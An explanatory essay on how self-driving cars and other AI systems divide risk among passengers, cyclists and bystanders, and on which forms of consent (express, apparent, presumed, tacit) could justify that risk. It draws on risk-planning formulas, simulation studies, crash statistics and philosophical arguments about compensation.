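# Whose consent counts when an AI system distributes risk among people who share a space

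## Risk, roles and kinds of consent

An AI system that drives a car, moves a robot or runs errands for one person also changes the risks to other people nearby, most of whom never agreed to it. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers who study the problem ask how such a system may divide risk among the people around it, and whose permission it needs first. These systems are already common. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had opened its driverless taxis (robotaxis) to riders in 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). They completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone that month, according to state regulator's data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

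### A shift of 20 centimetres

An automated car carries one passenger along a city street, with a lorry on its left and a cyclist on its right. The car moves 20 centimetres to the right without leaving its lane. Nobody reacts, and no accident is imminent. The move gives the passenger a little more protection from the lorry but leaves the cyclist a little less room to wobble.

Vehicles on sale already make such moves. In a notice for its 2022–2023 F-150 pickup, Ford describes a driver-assistance feature that makes space by "subtly shifting away from large vehicles in adjacent lanes", and promises a slider to switch it on or off. In *Controlling vehicle lateral lane positioning*, a patent assigned to Google, Dolgov and Urmson (2013) explain how software might calculate such a shift. The software identifies nearby objects, estimates when the car will be alongside each one, and sets a sideways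 distance to keep from it. It gives lorries a wide gap because they tend to wobble, and does the same for cyclists because a collision would hurt them more.

When the lane is too narrow for both gaps, the software can keep only one, drive down the middle and give up both, or rank the two by the kind of object on each side. When the vehicle is between a lorry and a small car, Dolgov and Urmson have it move towards the small car. When it is between a lorry and a cyclist, both reasons for a wide gap apply, so somebody has to decide beforehand which one takes priority.

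Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, argues that over millions of miles in the small-car case, lorry drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars. Goodall writes that this moves risk from one group to another "without anyone's consent".

Public debate about self-driving cars has mostly concerned a starker case. In the version Goodall retells, a child runs into the road near the mouth of a tunnel, and the car can either hit the child or swerve into the tunnel entrance and kill its occupant. The story derives from the trolley problem, the philosopher Philippa Foot's puzzle about a runaway tram that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Such puzzles are useful because they can expose faults in a rule. For example, a car that must always minimise total harm, and can only choose which of two motorcyclists to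 hit, would always hit the one wearing a helmet, which many people find unfair.

But the puzzle holds fixed nearly everything that varies on a real road. Drawing on the legal scholar Barbara Fried, Singh (2022) notes in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* that the puzzle involves one person making a single decision with certain results, with no chance to apply the reasoning to a larger number of cases. Krügel and Uhl (2022) argue in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that a forced choice between lives sets the probability of a crash to one and leaves only its severity to debate, whereas every manoeuvre in regular traffic redistributes both. Every driver chooses a position in the lane on every trip, though most will never be in a fatal collision.

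### Risk, person by person

In ordinary speech, "risk" can mean an unwanted event, its cause or its likelihood. Risk analysts use it to mean the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. In Goodall's example, a nuclear reactor with a 0.01% chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people has an expected loss of one life. When several people share a space, analysts need to calculate the risk to each person separately.

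An example with invented numbers shows why. Severity runs from 0 to 100, where 100 is death. Contact with the lorry scores 30 for the car's passenger and 1 for the lorry driver. Contact with the cyclist scores 80 for the cyclist and 1 for the passenger. The table gives the expected number of contacts in ten million passes and each person's risk over those passes.

| Position of the car | Contacts with lorry | Contacts with cyclist | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Lorry driver's risk |
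|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of lane | 2 | 1 | 61 | 80 | 2 |
| 20 cm towards cyclist | 1 | 2 | 32 | 160 | 1 |
| 20 cm towards lorry | 4 | 0.5 | 120.5 | 40 | 4 |

With the car in the centre of the lane, the passenger's risk is (2 × 30) + (1 × 1) = 61. Moving towards the cyclist almost halves the passenger's risk and doubles the cyclist's. Moving the other way does roughly the reverse. Staying in the centre is also a choice, since it gives each person a particular share of the risk.

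In any single pass these differences are tiny. Suppose, though, that each of September's Californian robotaxi rides had included ten such passes, about 15 million in all. On the invented odds, cars in the centre of the lane would have hit one or two cyclists that month, and cars 20 centimetres closer would have hit about three. Here the everyday case and the trolley problem meet. As Krügel and Uhl observe, crashes become unavoidable in the aggregate once a situation has recurred a million times, and by then the software has already settled who is likelier to be in them. (Respondents to their German survey, on average, placed the car closer to the vehicle with fewer people in it.)

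A single total can hide all this. Goodall reproduces a table from another Google patent, in which a car waiting behind a lorry might change lanes to get a better view of the traffic light. Hitting a pedestrian has a severity of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, for a penalty of 1. Losing the view from one of the car's cameras has a severity of 10 and a probability of 10%, also for a penalty of 1. The magnitudes are only examples, but adding the two penalties together hides the fact that the first falls on a person outside the car.

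The same encounter can also be riskier for one party than for the other. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, give two reasons. A collision between a car and a bicycle injures the cyclist far more than the people in the car. And one party may see the other well while being in the other's blind spot, so one can predict what comes next better than the other. In their simulations of 683 traffic scenarios, software that counted everyone's risk, instead of the car's alone, raised the car's risk by about 7 to 9% and lowered that of each other road user by 8 to 22%. The simulated road users did not react to the car, and the researchers set by hand how uncertain those road users were about its movements, so the percentages may not hold on real streets. But the result shows that how risk is divided between the car and everyone else depends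 on what the designers tell the software to minimise.

### User, co-user and bystander

Co-located people are all those close enough to an AI system's actions to be at risk from them. The user is the person whose instructions or goals the system serves. A co-user is another person it serves at the same time, such as a second passenger. A bystander faces risk from the system without using or instructing it.

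User, co-user and bystander are roles, and a person can move through all three within an hour. A woman leaving work is a bystander when a robotaxi pulls in to the kerb beside her. She becomes a co-user when she gets in with the colleague who ordered it. Halfway home she gets out and orders another car herself, which makes her a user. Outside her door she steps around a robot delivering a neighbour's food, and she is a bystander again. Nothing she agreed to as a passenger gave anyone permission to operate that robot near her.

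Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. On those miles, the cars put only bystanders at risk.

Purely digital agents raise the same issue. Singh imagines an agent that posts a photograph of its user, Alice, with her friends. Alice may have agreed, but her friends' privacy is also at stake, and Singh argues that the agent needs their consent too. In *When Exceptions are the Norm*, a paper on consent between people and robots, Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019) propose calling people in social spaces "interactants" instead of "users", since robots also meet people who do not use them. The term rightly includes bystanders, but it doesn't distinguish them from the person giving the orders, and that difference matters a great deal for questions of permission.

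### Consent, preference and interest

Consent is a person's permission, and it can make acceptable what would otherwise wrong that person. A diner consents by telling a robot waiter, "You may take my plate." A preference is what someone would like to happen. For instance, people generally prefer a robot to approach them from the front. A designer can weigh that preference against speed or floor space, but a person who has it has not invited the robot over. An interest is what is good for a person, whether or not that person wants it or knows about it. The cyclist has an interest in a wide gap even if she never notices the car.

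A person's preferences, consent and interests can differ, as in an example from Sarathy and colleagues where a robot pushes someone from behind, out of the path of an oncoming car. The person would normally dislike being approached from behind and has not agreed to it, but the push plainly serves their interests. The three also differ when a car overtakes a bicycle. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) presents respondents with an automated car that crosses a little way into the opposite lane to pass a cyclist. The passenger wants to reach the office on time, the cyclist needs a safe distance, and a policymaker has painted a solid double line to keep cars out of that lane. All three people have a claim on how the car drives, but none of their claims amounts to permission.

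Preferences differ from consent, but they are a tempting substitute because engineers can measure and average them. If nine in ten diners like their table cleared early, a robot waiter that clears early will please most customers but still lack the tenth diner's permission.

Consent is both something a person decides and something a person communicates. Singh reports that, as a result, someone who acts without another person's real agreement does wrong, but is culpable only if they also do not believe that the person agreed. A waiter who misreads a gesture and takes a half-full plate does wrong but is not culpable, because they believe the diner agreed.

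### The legal forms

Sarathy and colleagues sort consent into kinds using the common law of intentional torts, which covers civil wrongs such as battery (harmful contact) and false imprisonment. They treat the law as a guide to everyday norms and do not propose any legal status for robots.

Actual consent is a person's real willingness to let something happen. Express consent shows that willingness in words, and inferred consent shows it in conduct. A robotaxi passenger who taps "accept" gives express consent. Motional, a robotaxi company, has riders acknowledge a "potential risk of serious bodily injury and death". A friend who climbs in after the passenger shows willingness by conduct. Under Waymo's terms, last updated in October 2023, riding as a guest counts as agreement, and the person who ordered the car must make sure that guests agree (Waymo, 2023).

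Actual consent permits only what the person agreed to. A restaurant guest who holds out his arms so that the head waiter can take his coat has not agreed to a pat-down. Consent is invalid if it is given under duress, if its conditions are unmet, or if the person lacks capacity. Children lack capacity in law, so Waymo requires a parent's or guardian's consent before a rider brings along someone else's child. Intoxicated people also lack capacity, which is a problem for a service that people may order because they have been drinking.

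A person can also withdraw consent at any time. Waymo's terms mention a pullover button for passengers who need to get out early, but a cyclist on the same road has no such button.

A tap on a screen is doubtful evidence of real willingness. In contract law, consent depends on outward performance, so the tap can bind a passenger who has read nothing, whereas in tort law, as Sarathy and colleagues describe it, consent depends on a state of mind. Singh adds that people accept whatever terms a company offers because the terms are complex and non-negotiable. Waymo's terms do at least preserve its liability for injuries caused by its own negligence or a defect in its service.

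Consent is apparent when a person has not agreed but the actor reasonably believes that she has. For example, a hospital robot might roll into a lift after a visitor steps back against the wall, seemingly to make room but in fact because the robot frightens her. Apparent consent can protect the robot's operator from liability, although the act still wrongs the visitor. The operator's belief may be based on the visitor's conduct, other people's conduct or custom. Apparent consent does not protect an operator who knew that the visitor objected or whose belief was unreasonable.

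Custom does not easily extend this form of consent to the cyclist. People in a busy restaurant put up with the occasional bump, and people who ride in traffic could be said to accept what ordinarily happens there, but a cyclist who does not accept it can show this only by staying off the road. Singh recounts the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's parallel objection to John Locke, who inferred consent to government from mere residence. If living somewhere counts as consent, people who refuse get exactly the same treatment as people who agree, so consent makes no difference.

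Presumed consent applies when an actor knows that a person has not agreed but reasonably believes that she would if asked. In an example from Sarathy and colleagues, a passer-by pushes a child out of the way of traffic, breaking his arm, and is not liable. The same reasoning could cover a delivery robot that shoved a pedestrian out of the way of a reversing van. Presumed consent usually arises in emergencies, but it also covers tapping a stranger's shoulder to ask for directions. The actor bears a high burden of justifying the contact, for example by showing that it was minor and customary. The presumption fails if there is good reason to think that the person would have refused.

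Pushing a child out of danger is a poor comparison for the lane shift, because the push saves the child who suffers it, whereas moving towards the cyclist adds to her risk for the passenger's benefit. The claim that she would agree needs further support, perhaps evidence that the car's driving overall leaves cyclists safer than human drivers do.

Constructive consent goes further, since it holds even against an explicit refusal. For example, a police officer at the scene of an accident can lawfully make a driver wait in his car even if he demands to leave. The legal test is only whether a reasonable person would consent in the circumstances. A robotaxi might need something similar if a passenger demanded to get out in a live motorway lane and the car carried on to the next safe stopping place. This form of consent permits only minor acts with a social justification, and Sarathy and colleagues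 call it controversial because it disregards what the person says. A 20-centimetre shift is minor in any one pass, but a taxi company doesn't hold a public office as the police officer does.

The last category, reluctant consent, concerns how willingly a person goes along, and it has little legal force of its own. For example, a taxi driver might take a route through a part of town that the passenger associates with past trauma, and the passenger might look away but say nothing. The driver could probably plead apparent consent, but Sarathy and colleagues think the driver should still notice the passenger's discomfort and look for another route. If the driver offers a gentler route and the passenger declines it, the driver's position improves because the passenger has knowingly taken on the risk. A robotaxi has no driver to notice discomfort, so it will treat silence as agreement unless its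 designers have it offer alternatives.

These doctrines all developed around deliberate acts such as touching, taking and confining, but a car that edges towards a cyclist usually touches nobody. For careless conduct, the law has the related doctrine of assumption of risk, which often treats a person who takes on a danger as having consented to it. This describes the passenger fairly well, because she chose the car and accepted its terms. The cyclist and the lorry driver did neither, yet the car altered their risks too. If only the user has agreed to anything, the system's effect on everyone else needs some other justification.

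## Finding out who is exposed and to how much risk

Before justifying a risk to people who never agreed to it, a designer has to find out who those people are and how much risk each of them faces. This means listing everyone an action could harm, setting out the available actions (including doing nothing), estimating each person's risk under each action, and recording who benefits.

In an example with invented numbers, a robotaxi carrying a sleeping passenger approaches flashing lights that its software cannot interpret. The car can stop in its lane or pull across a cycle lane to the kerb. Severity again runs from 0 to 100, and the table shows each person's risk over a million such stops.

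| Person | Stop in lane | Pull in to kerb | Gain from the ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeping passenger | 20 | 8 | Gets home |
| Driver behind | 15 | 3 | None |
| Cyclist in the cycle lane | 2 | 60 | None |
| Patient waiting for an ambulance stuck behind the car | 50 | 5 | None |
| Total | 87 | 76 | |

The patient's risk of 50 means that one stop in two million delays an ambulance long enough that she dies (0.5 × 100). She may be a mile away, beyond the range of the car's sensors. If the designer forgets her, the totals become 37 for stopping in the lane and 71 for pulling in, so stopping looks much safer. When she is included, pulling in has the lower total, although it gives the cyclist thirty times as much risk. Any method of trading off these risks, including adding up the rows, requires the right rows.

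The last column matters because only the passenger gets anything in return for the risk. The company that runs the car also belongs in the record because it collects the fare and bears no bodily risk. Reviewers may also want to note losses other than injury, such as a bystander having less control over what happens next.

### People who are easy to miss

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe real incidents involving people a designer could easily overlook, such as emergency crews. San Francisco's crews reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department's count later rose to 74. Nobody definitively showed that these incidents harmed anyone. But a robotaxi often stops because its software cannot handle a situation safely, so an assessment that counts only crashes would record a car blocking a fire engine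 as a success.

Eleven of those 74 incidents happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with some of the city's heaviest demand for emergency services. The cluster shows that people in one neighbourhood bore an outsized share of the risk while the companies gained test miles. It does not prove that the cars drove worse there, because any district with many emergency calls will have more blocked fire engines.

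A system can also lose track of an exposed person partway through an incident. Koopman and Widen describe a case in which a vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but struck her. The robotaxi's software then lost track of her, and the car pulled over with her underneath. Krügel noted in a 2024 doctoral dissertation that manufacturers often did not design automated vehicles to detect collisions reliably, and that regulations did not require them to.

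Children may be exposed to risk both outside the car and inside it. Koopman and Widen mention a vehicle that, with its driving automation on, hit a child getting off a school bus. In September 2026, Waymo began letting 13- to 17-year-olds in Nashville order driverless rides through an account linked to a parent's. The adult who set up the account may be at work during the ride.

A sleeping passenger cannot brace herself, press the pullover button or get out if the car stops somewhere dangerous, yet she is easy to count as an ordinary occupant. Software can also overlook people in other vehicles. One robotaxi's software tracked the front half of an articulated bus but ignored the back half, and the car drove into the back half.

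### From a collision to an injury

Once a person is on the list, the designer needs to estimate how much risk each action would pose to them. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes open-source software that does this while the car is moving. It generates many possible paths for the car and predicts where everyone nearby will go. Because the predictions are uncertain, it calculates a probability of collision for each path, then estimates how badly the collision would hurt each party.

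The harm estimate starts with how abruptly the collision would change each party's velocity. For party A colliding with party B, the formula is:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root gives the two parties' relative speed. The fraction divides the change in velocity between them, with the lighter party undergoing more of it. The formula follows from conservation of momentum if the two move together after the impact.

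Suppose a car of 1,800 kg travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) collides at right angles with a cyclist riding at 5 metres per second. She and her bicycle together weigh 90 kg. The cosine of 90 degrees is zero, so the relative speed is √(100 + 25), or about 11.2 metres per second. The car's velocity changes by 90/1,890 of the relative speed, about 0.5 metres per second, and the cyclist's by 1,800/1,890, about 10.6 metres per second. Her velocity changes twenty times as much because the car has twenty times the combined mass of her and her bicycle.

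The angle of the collision matters too. If the car ran into her from behind at the same speeds, her velocity would change by 4.8 metres per second, but in a head-on collision it would change by 14.3. The car can also be the vulnerable party. If an 18-tonne lorry hit it at right angles, with both travelling at 10 metres per second, the car's velocity would change by 12.9 metres per second and the lorry's by 1.3.

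A second formula turns the change of velocity into harm, H, on a scale from 0 to 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

This is an S-shaped logistic curve, which Geisslinger and colleagues fitted to US crash records so that H matches the probability of a serious injury (grade 3 or above on a standard medical scale). The constant c₀ sets the starting level, c₁ sets how quickly harm rises with the change in velocity, and c_area adjusts for the part of the vehicle that is hit. The curve for people inside vehicles is different from the one for pedestrians and cyclists.

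With invented constants (c₀ = 5, c₁ = 0.4 and c_area = 0), the cyclist in the right-angle collision has a 32% chance of serious injury. If the car slows to 5 metres per second, her change of velocity falls by 37%, to 6.7 metres per second, but her chance of serious injury falls by 72%, to 9%. A designer therefore has to calculate the chance of injury as well as the change of velocity.

The software multiplies H by the probability of collision at each moment along the path and keeps the largest result as that person's risk. It doesn't add the results because the probabilities at successive moments are not independent, so a sum would count the same collision repeatedly. Each road user then has one risk number for each path, as in the robotaxi table.

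### The same encounter from both sides

Geisslinger and colleagues use the car's predictions to calculate the probability of a collision. Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the other party may have more or less information than the car, and they say that the earlier software allows for no differences between the two sides. This overstates the problem for severity, because the earlier software's formula gives very different results for the cyclist and the car. But the objection holds for knowledge, as when the car is in another driver's blind spot.

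Their planner therefore makes two estimates for every encounter: the car's risk from the other road user, and that road user's risk from the car. For the second, it assumes that the other person expects the car to follow its planned path, with some uncertainty about exactly where it will go. The researchers had the planner minimise one of three costs. The egoistic cost is the car's average risk from the other road users. The altruistic cost is their average risk from the car. The collective cost is the mean of the two. In each case, the planner adds up the risks over the next few moments and weighs them against keeping to its route and speed.

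The lane example from the previous section shows how much the choice matters. Ignoring timing and travel goals, its invented risks give these costs:

| Position of the car | Egoistic cost | Altruistic cost | Collective cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of lane | 30.5 | 41 | 35.8 |
| 20 cm towards cyclist | 16 | 80.5 | 48.3 |
| 20 cm towards lorry | 60.3 | 22 | 41.1 |

An egoistic car moves towards the cyclist, an altruistic car moves towards the lorry, and a collective car stays in the centre.

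Tolksdorf and colleagues tested the three costs in their 683 simulated scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where traffic merges, and 65 from recordings of a US highway. They ran each scenario seven times, once with the egoistic cost and three times with each of the other two, for which they set the other road users' uncertainty about the car to low, moderate or high.

In one T-junction scenario, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the other two waited for it to pass. In a merging scenario, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap when the drivers around it could predict its movements well. When they could not, it slowed and took a larger gap further back.

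The exchange of risk described earlier (7.5% to 8.7% more for the car, 8.4% to 22.3% less for each other road user) came from replacing the egoistic cost with the collective one. The altruistic cost produced the highest total risk, because it put a lot of risk on the car without consistently protecting others much better than the collective cost did. The collective cost slowed the car only slightly. At T-junctions, the car covered an average of 51.7 to 52.0 metres per run under the collective cost, compared with 52.3 under the egoistic cost and as little as 46.4 under the altruistic one.

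A planner designed to minimise total risk should do well on that measure, so it is more informative that a small increase in risk for the car produced a larger reduction for everyone else. How far that ratio applies to real streets is uncertain, because two limits already mentioned compound each other. The simulated road users do not react, and the researchers set uncertainty by hand, at one level for everyone in a scenario. On a real road, a driver who cannot predict the car may fail to avoid it, but in a simulation where nobody reacts, her uncertainty can't cause a collision. Some of the reduction is therefore in estimated risk and may not correspond to fewer crashes.

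The study also leaves out risks between other road users, so a lorry that swerved away from the car and into a cyclist would not count. Its severity model only partly captures the difference between the two sides, and the researchers expect a better model to make the estimated risks more unequal.

### Crash records by type of road user

Designers can check their models against crash records if the records separate people inside vehicles from people outside. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, separates them in *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026).

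| US road deaths | 2024 | 2025 (estimate) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in cars and other passenger vehicles | 22,713 | 20,490 | −10% |
| Pedestrians | 7,080 | 6,529 | −8% |
| Motorcyclists | 6,228 | 5,758 | −8% |
| Cyclists | 1,103 | 1,148 | +4% |
| All road users | 39,254 | 36,640 | −7% |

Total US road deaths fell while cyclists' deaths rose. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports that the total kept falling in the first half of 2026, to 16,750 from 17,175 a year earlier. The total doesn't show whether cyclists' deaths also fell.

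The longer trend for cyclists looks worse, though part of it may come from a change in definition. TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026), a report from a US transport research group, puts cyclists' deaths at 891 in 2020, which means they rose 29% by 2025. NHTSA counted riders of motorised bicycles as motorists until 2022, when it began counting them as cyclists.

Measuring risk also requires comparing deaths with how far people travel. TRIP reports that in 2024, motorcyclists died 36 times as often per mile as people in cars. These records have no equivalent figure for pedestrians and cyclists because the official mileage covers only motor vehicles.

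Crashes involving large lorries killed 5,340 people in 2024. About seven in ten of the dead were in other vehicles, and about one in six were in the lorry. These shares can be calculated from Overdrive's *Traffic fatalities trend down in 2025*, which gives the change in deaths for each group as both a number and a percentage.

Waymo compares its driverless cars' crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Over 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, its cars had 7 pedestrian crashes with a reported injury, against 93 expected of human drivers. For cyclists the figures were 9 against 65, and for motorcyclists 8 against 43. Someone would need this kind of evidence to presume a cyclist's agreement to share the road with these cars.

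The human figures are adjusted upward because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without the adjustment, they would be about 63 for pedestrians and 44 for cyclists, so the gap would remain. The comparison covers ordinary streets but not motorways, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. A comparison with human drivers also doesn't settle how the car should choose between two positions in a lane, since both could be safer for the cyclist than a human driver would be.

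The injury figures do not show how the benefit divides between passengers and everyone else. Federal crash reports give only the worst injury in each crash, so Waymo cannot use them to calculate a rate per injured person. Its airbag figures give a partial indication. Airbags went off in Waymo's own cars 0.05 times per million miles, compared with 1.06 for human-driven cars, a rate 95% lower. Counting airbags in any vehicle involved, the rates were 0.29 and 1.61. Subtracting the first pair of rates from the second gives the rate of crashes in which airbags went off only in another vehicle. That rate was 0.24 for Waymo and 0.55 for human-driven cars, a little over 50% lower for Waymo.

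On this measure, people outside the Waymo benefited too, but less than the people in it. In Los Angeles they did not benefit at all (0.28 against 0.23), although that result is based on only about 19 crashes. Other drivers running into the back of Waymo's cars may explain part of the difference, since a rear-end collision is more likely to set off the airbags of the car behind. The figures include every crash, whoever was at fault.

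### How errors enter

The most serious error is leaving a person out of the calculation. Geisslinger and colleagues add up risk over the road users the car has detected, so a child behind a parked van adds nothing to the total, and the software treats a blind spot like an empty road. A designer can reduce this error by adding a hypothetical pedestrian wherever the sensors cannot see, but the car will then drive more slowly past every van.

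Injury data introduce subtler errors. The crash records behind the harm curves come from police reports. If minor crashes often go unreported, the curves will overstate the chance of serious injury in a crash, while a simple count of crashes will understate how often people get hurt. If reporting also differs between cyclists and drivers, comparisons between them will be wrong too. Geisslinger and colleagues corrected one such bias, against front-seat passengers, by making the model treat impacts on the left and right sides alike.

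They left out age and sex deliberately, in line with ethics committees' requirements that cars should not judge people by personal characteristics. This stops a car from treating an old person's life as worth less. But an 80-year-old is likely to suffer more than a 20-year-old from the same blow, so a model that omits age will underestimate her risk, and the car will give her too little room. NHTSA estimates that 8,039 people aged 65 or over died on US roads in 2025, more than a fifth of all road deaths. One compromise is to assume that every pedestrian is as fragile as an old person, which would protect old people without the car having to guess anyone's age.

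The harm from small errors also adds up with repetition. In an update on its safety record, Waymo reported that its cars drive over 4 million miles a week, or more than 200 million a year. At that rate, a fault that injures a cyclist once in 100 million miles will injure about two a year. Risk adds up for an individual too. Suppose 20 robotaxis pass the same cyclist on each of 250 working days a year, or 50,000 times in ten years. If each pass carries the two-in-ten-million chance of contact from the lane example, her chance of being hit over the decade is about 1%, compared with 0.5% if the cars stay in the centre.

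Designers have to estimate differences like this with models, because counting crashes would take too long. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing one contact per ten million passes from two, at the usual 5% significance level, a company would need about 235 million passes in each position. At the 15 million passes a month imagined for California's robotaxis, that would take more than two and a half years, and the cars would hit about 70 cyclists.

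## Deciding whose agreement is needed

A passenger can consent only to her own risk. In the lane example, she could let the car move 20 centimetres towards the lorry to give the cyclist more room, although this would almost double her risk. If a colleague is asleep beside her, the move almost doubles his risk too, and she cannot agree to that for him. She also cannot authorise the opposite move, which would protect her by increasing the cyclist's risk.

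A passenger's consent, even to her own risk, counts only if it is informed and voluntary. Menon and Alexander, in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, point out that informed consent requires an accurate idea of the risk, and that people's ideas of it differ. They cite a study from Singapore in which people with high incomes and urban homes, who stood to gain most from automated cars, were more willing to accept the danger. Passengers may also picture a smaller risk if they are told that the car is safer than a human driver than if they are told how many crashes the company expects this year. Consent is less voluntary when a passenger takes a robotaxi because she has missed the last bus than when she chooses it over a train.

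A parent's authority to consent to risk for a child depends on the child's interests. A parent can accept the ordinary risk of a car ride to school because the child needs to get there, but has no comparable authority to expose the child to extra risk just to get to work sooner. Other adult passengers can consent for themselves, so the consent of the person who ordered the car does not replace theirs.

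### Using the road as a form of agreement

People outside the car may have already agreed to the risk by being on the street. Philosophers call this tacit consent, meaning agreement given through conduct rather than words. Because it is easy to claim that someone has consented this way, tacit consent should count only if the person knows roughly what she is accepting, has a reasonable alternative, and can refuse without giving up something she is entitled to.

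Choice can weaken a complaint about risk. Kauppinen's *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* recounts an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in which officials move hazardous material to a safe place. A person who had ample warning and a real chance to keep away may have no complaint if the material harms her. A few road users are in a similar position. A club cyclist who rides for pleasure, passes signs announcing a robotaxi test and ignores an equally good route one street over has arguably accepted some risk. But if a nurse cycles the same street to a night shift because no bus runs at that hour, she hasn't accepted the risk just by being there.

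People also often don't know about the risks they are exposed to. In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethical Tension Between Occupant and Non-Occupant Safety* (Borenstein, Herkert and Miller, 2019) quotes US accident investigators' preliminary finding that the software detected the need for emergency braking 1.3 seconds before impact. To reduce erratic driving, Uber had disabled emergency braking while the car was under computer control. It relied on the person behind the wheel to intervene, but the software was not designed to alert them. Whatever risks Herzberg accepted by crossing the road, she had no way of knowing that the car's emergency braking was disabled.

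Some engineers propose that cyclists carry electronic devices that automated cars can detect. Borenstein and colleagues object that this shifts responsibility from carmakers to cyclists, and that designers might come to depend on the devices, which would endanger any cyclist who left one at home. Carrying a device also would not show that a cyclist consents to the risk, since she may carry it only to avoid being hit.

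The third condition, a way to refuse, is the hardest to meet on a public road, because a cyclist can refuse only by leaving it. Menon and Alexander note that nobody explicitly consented to the risk from human drivers either, so the lack of consent is not an objection to automated cars alone. But people who have put up with one distribution of risk have not agreed to another, even one with fewer total deaths.

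### If everyone could refuse

A stricter company might require consent from everyone its cars put at risk, so that one refusal stops the car. If a trip exposes 1,000 people and each independently has a 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree is about 1 in 23,000.

Asking faster would not help much, because every option exposes somebody. The passenger could veto driving in the middle of the lane because moving right would protect her better, and the cyclist could veto it because moving left would protect the cyclist better. Cancelling the trip might harm a passenger on her way to hospital. If everyone exposed to any risk could forbid it, nobody could drive, and many other activities would stop too.

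In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, a book that defends strong individual rights, Nozick (1974) considered the obvious fix of requiring consent only above some level of risk, and found no principled way to set that level. Suppose an action violates someone's rights whenever its expected harm to her is at least as great as the smallest certain harm that would violate them. People who believe in natural rights usually hold that stealing even a penny violates them, so the threshold would be a penny's worth of expected harm.

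A one-cent limit is low. Goodall reports that in 2015 the US Department of Transportation recommended valuing the prevention of one death at $9.4 million. At that rate, a penny is worth a 1-in-940-million chance of death. In the lane example, a car in the centre of the lane gives the cyclist a 1-in-10-million chance of a collision four fifths as bad as death. That risk is valued at about 75 cents, or 75 times the limit, before the car moves towards her.

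A higher limit would let the car pass, but someone would have to justify setting it at that level. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, adds that a limit on probability alone ignores the purpose of the risk. Nozick uses Russian roulette as a comparison. A railway may endanger a passer-by as much as being forced to play one round with one bullet and a very large number of chambers, yet people allow the railway because trains are useful. Limits on single acts also don't account for how small risks add up.

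### Paying for the risk

If people's permission can't be obtained, compensating them might be an alternative. Nozick sets out three ways to treat a risky action: forbid it, allow it if the actor compensates anyone it harms, or allow it if the actor compensates everyone it puts at risk. Full compensation leaves a person no worse off than if the action had never happened.

Nozick does not think people may do anything to others as long as they compensate them. One reason is that allowing this would make people afraid. A man who hears that a neighbour broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think the neighbour lucky. But if a stranger tells him, "I may break your arm next month, and if I do I'll pay you $2,000", he will spend the month afraid. People who are never attacked would also be afraid, and nobody would compensate them. Another reason is that someone who takes first and pays later pays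 only enough to cover the owner's loss, whereas the owner might have got a share of the taker's gain by bargaining beforehand.

Compensation can therefore replace consent only where the act causes no such fear and where getting agreement beforehand is impossible or would take a great deal of time, effort or money, though Nozick admits he has no exact rule for how much. Traffic fits this description fairly well, because a driver cannot find out in the morning which cyclists they will pass and negotiate with each of them. A hospital robot about to share a lift with one visitor can wait and ask, so compensation would not replace consent there.

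A designer can still use prices to assess the 20-centimetre shift. At the same $9.4 million, moving towards the cyclist takes about 75 cents' worth of safety from her per pass and gives the passenger about 27 cents' worth. The passenger would not buy the extra room from the cyclist at a fair price, so the car makes the shift only because the passenger doesn't have to pay for it.

This answer fails for death, because no payment leaves a dead person as well off as before. Nozick suggests that the next best option may be to pay everyone exposed to the risk, but concedes that calculating and delivering the payments would be enormously cumbersome. Goodall warns against reading the $9.4 million as a fee for killing someone. Officials use the figure to decide which safety improvements to buy when nobody knows whom they will save. Goodall suggests that the value a planner puts on a life should rise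 steeply as that person's death becomes more likely, rather than in proportion to the probability.

### Exchanging risks

A person can be exposed to a risk, benefit from it, decide on it, or do more than one of these. In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) proposes sorting people by these roles and looking for ethically problematic combinations. A robotaxi company, for example, decides on the risk and benefits from it without being exposed to it.

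In Hansson's general view, everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others without good reason. This right is overridden when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but each gets to drive. On this view, a system that puts a cyclist at risk must leave her better off, however large its total benefit.

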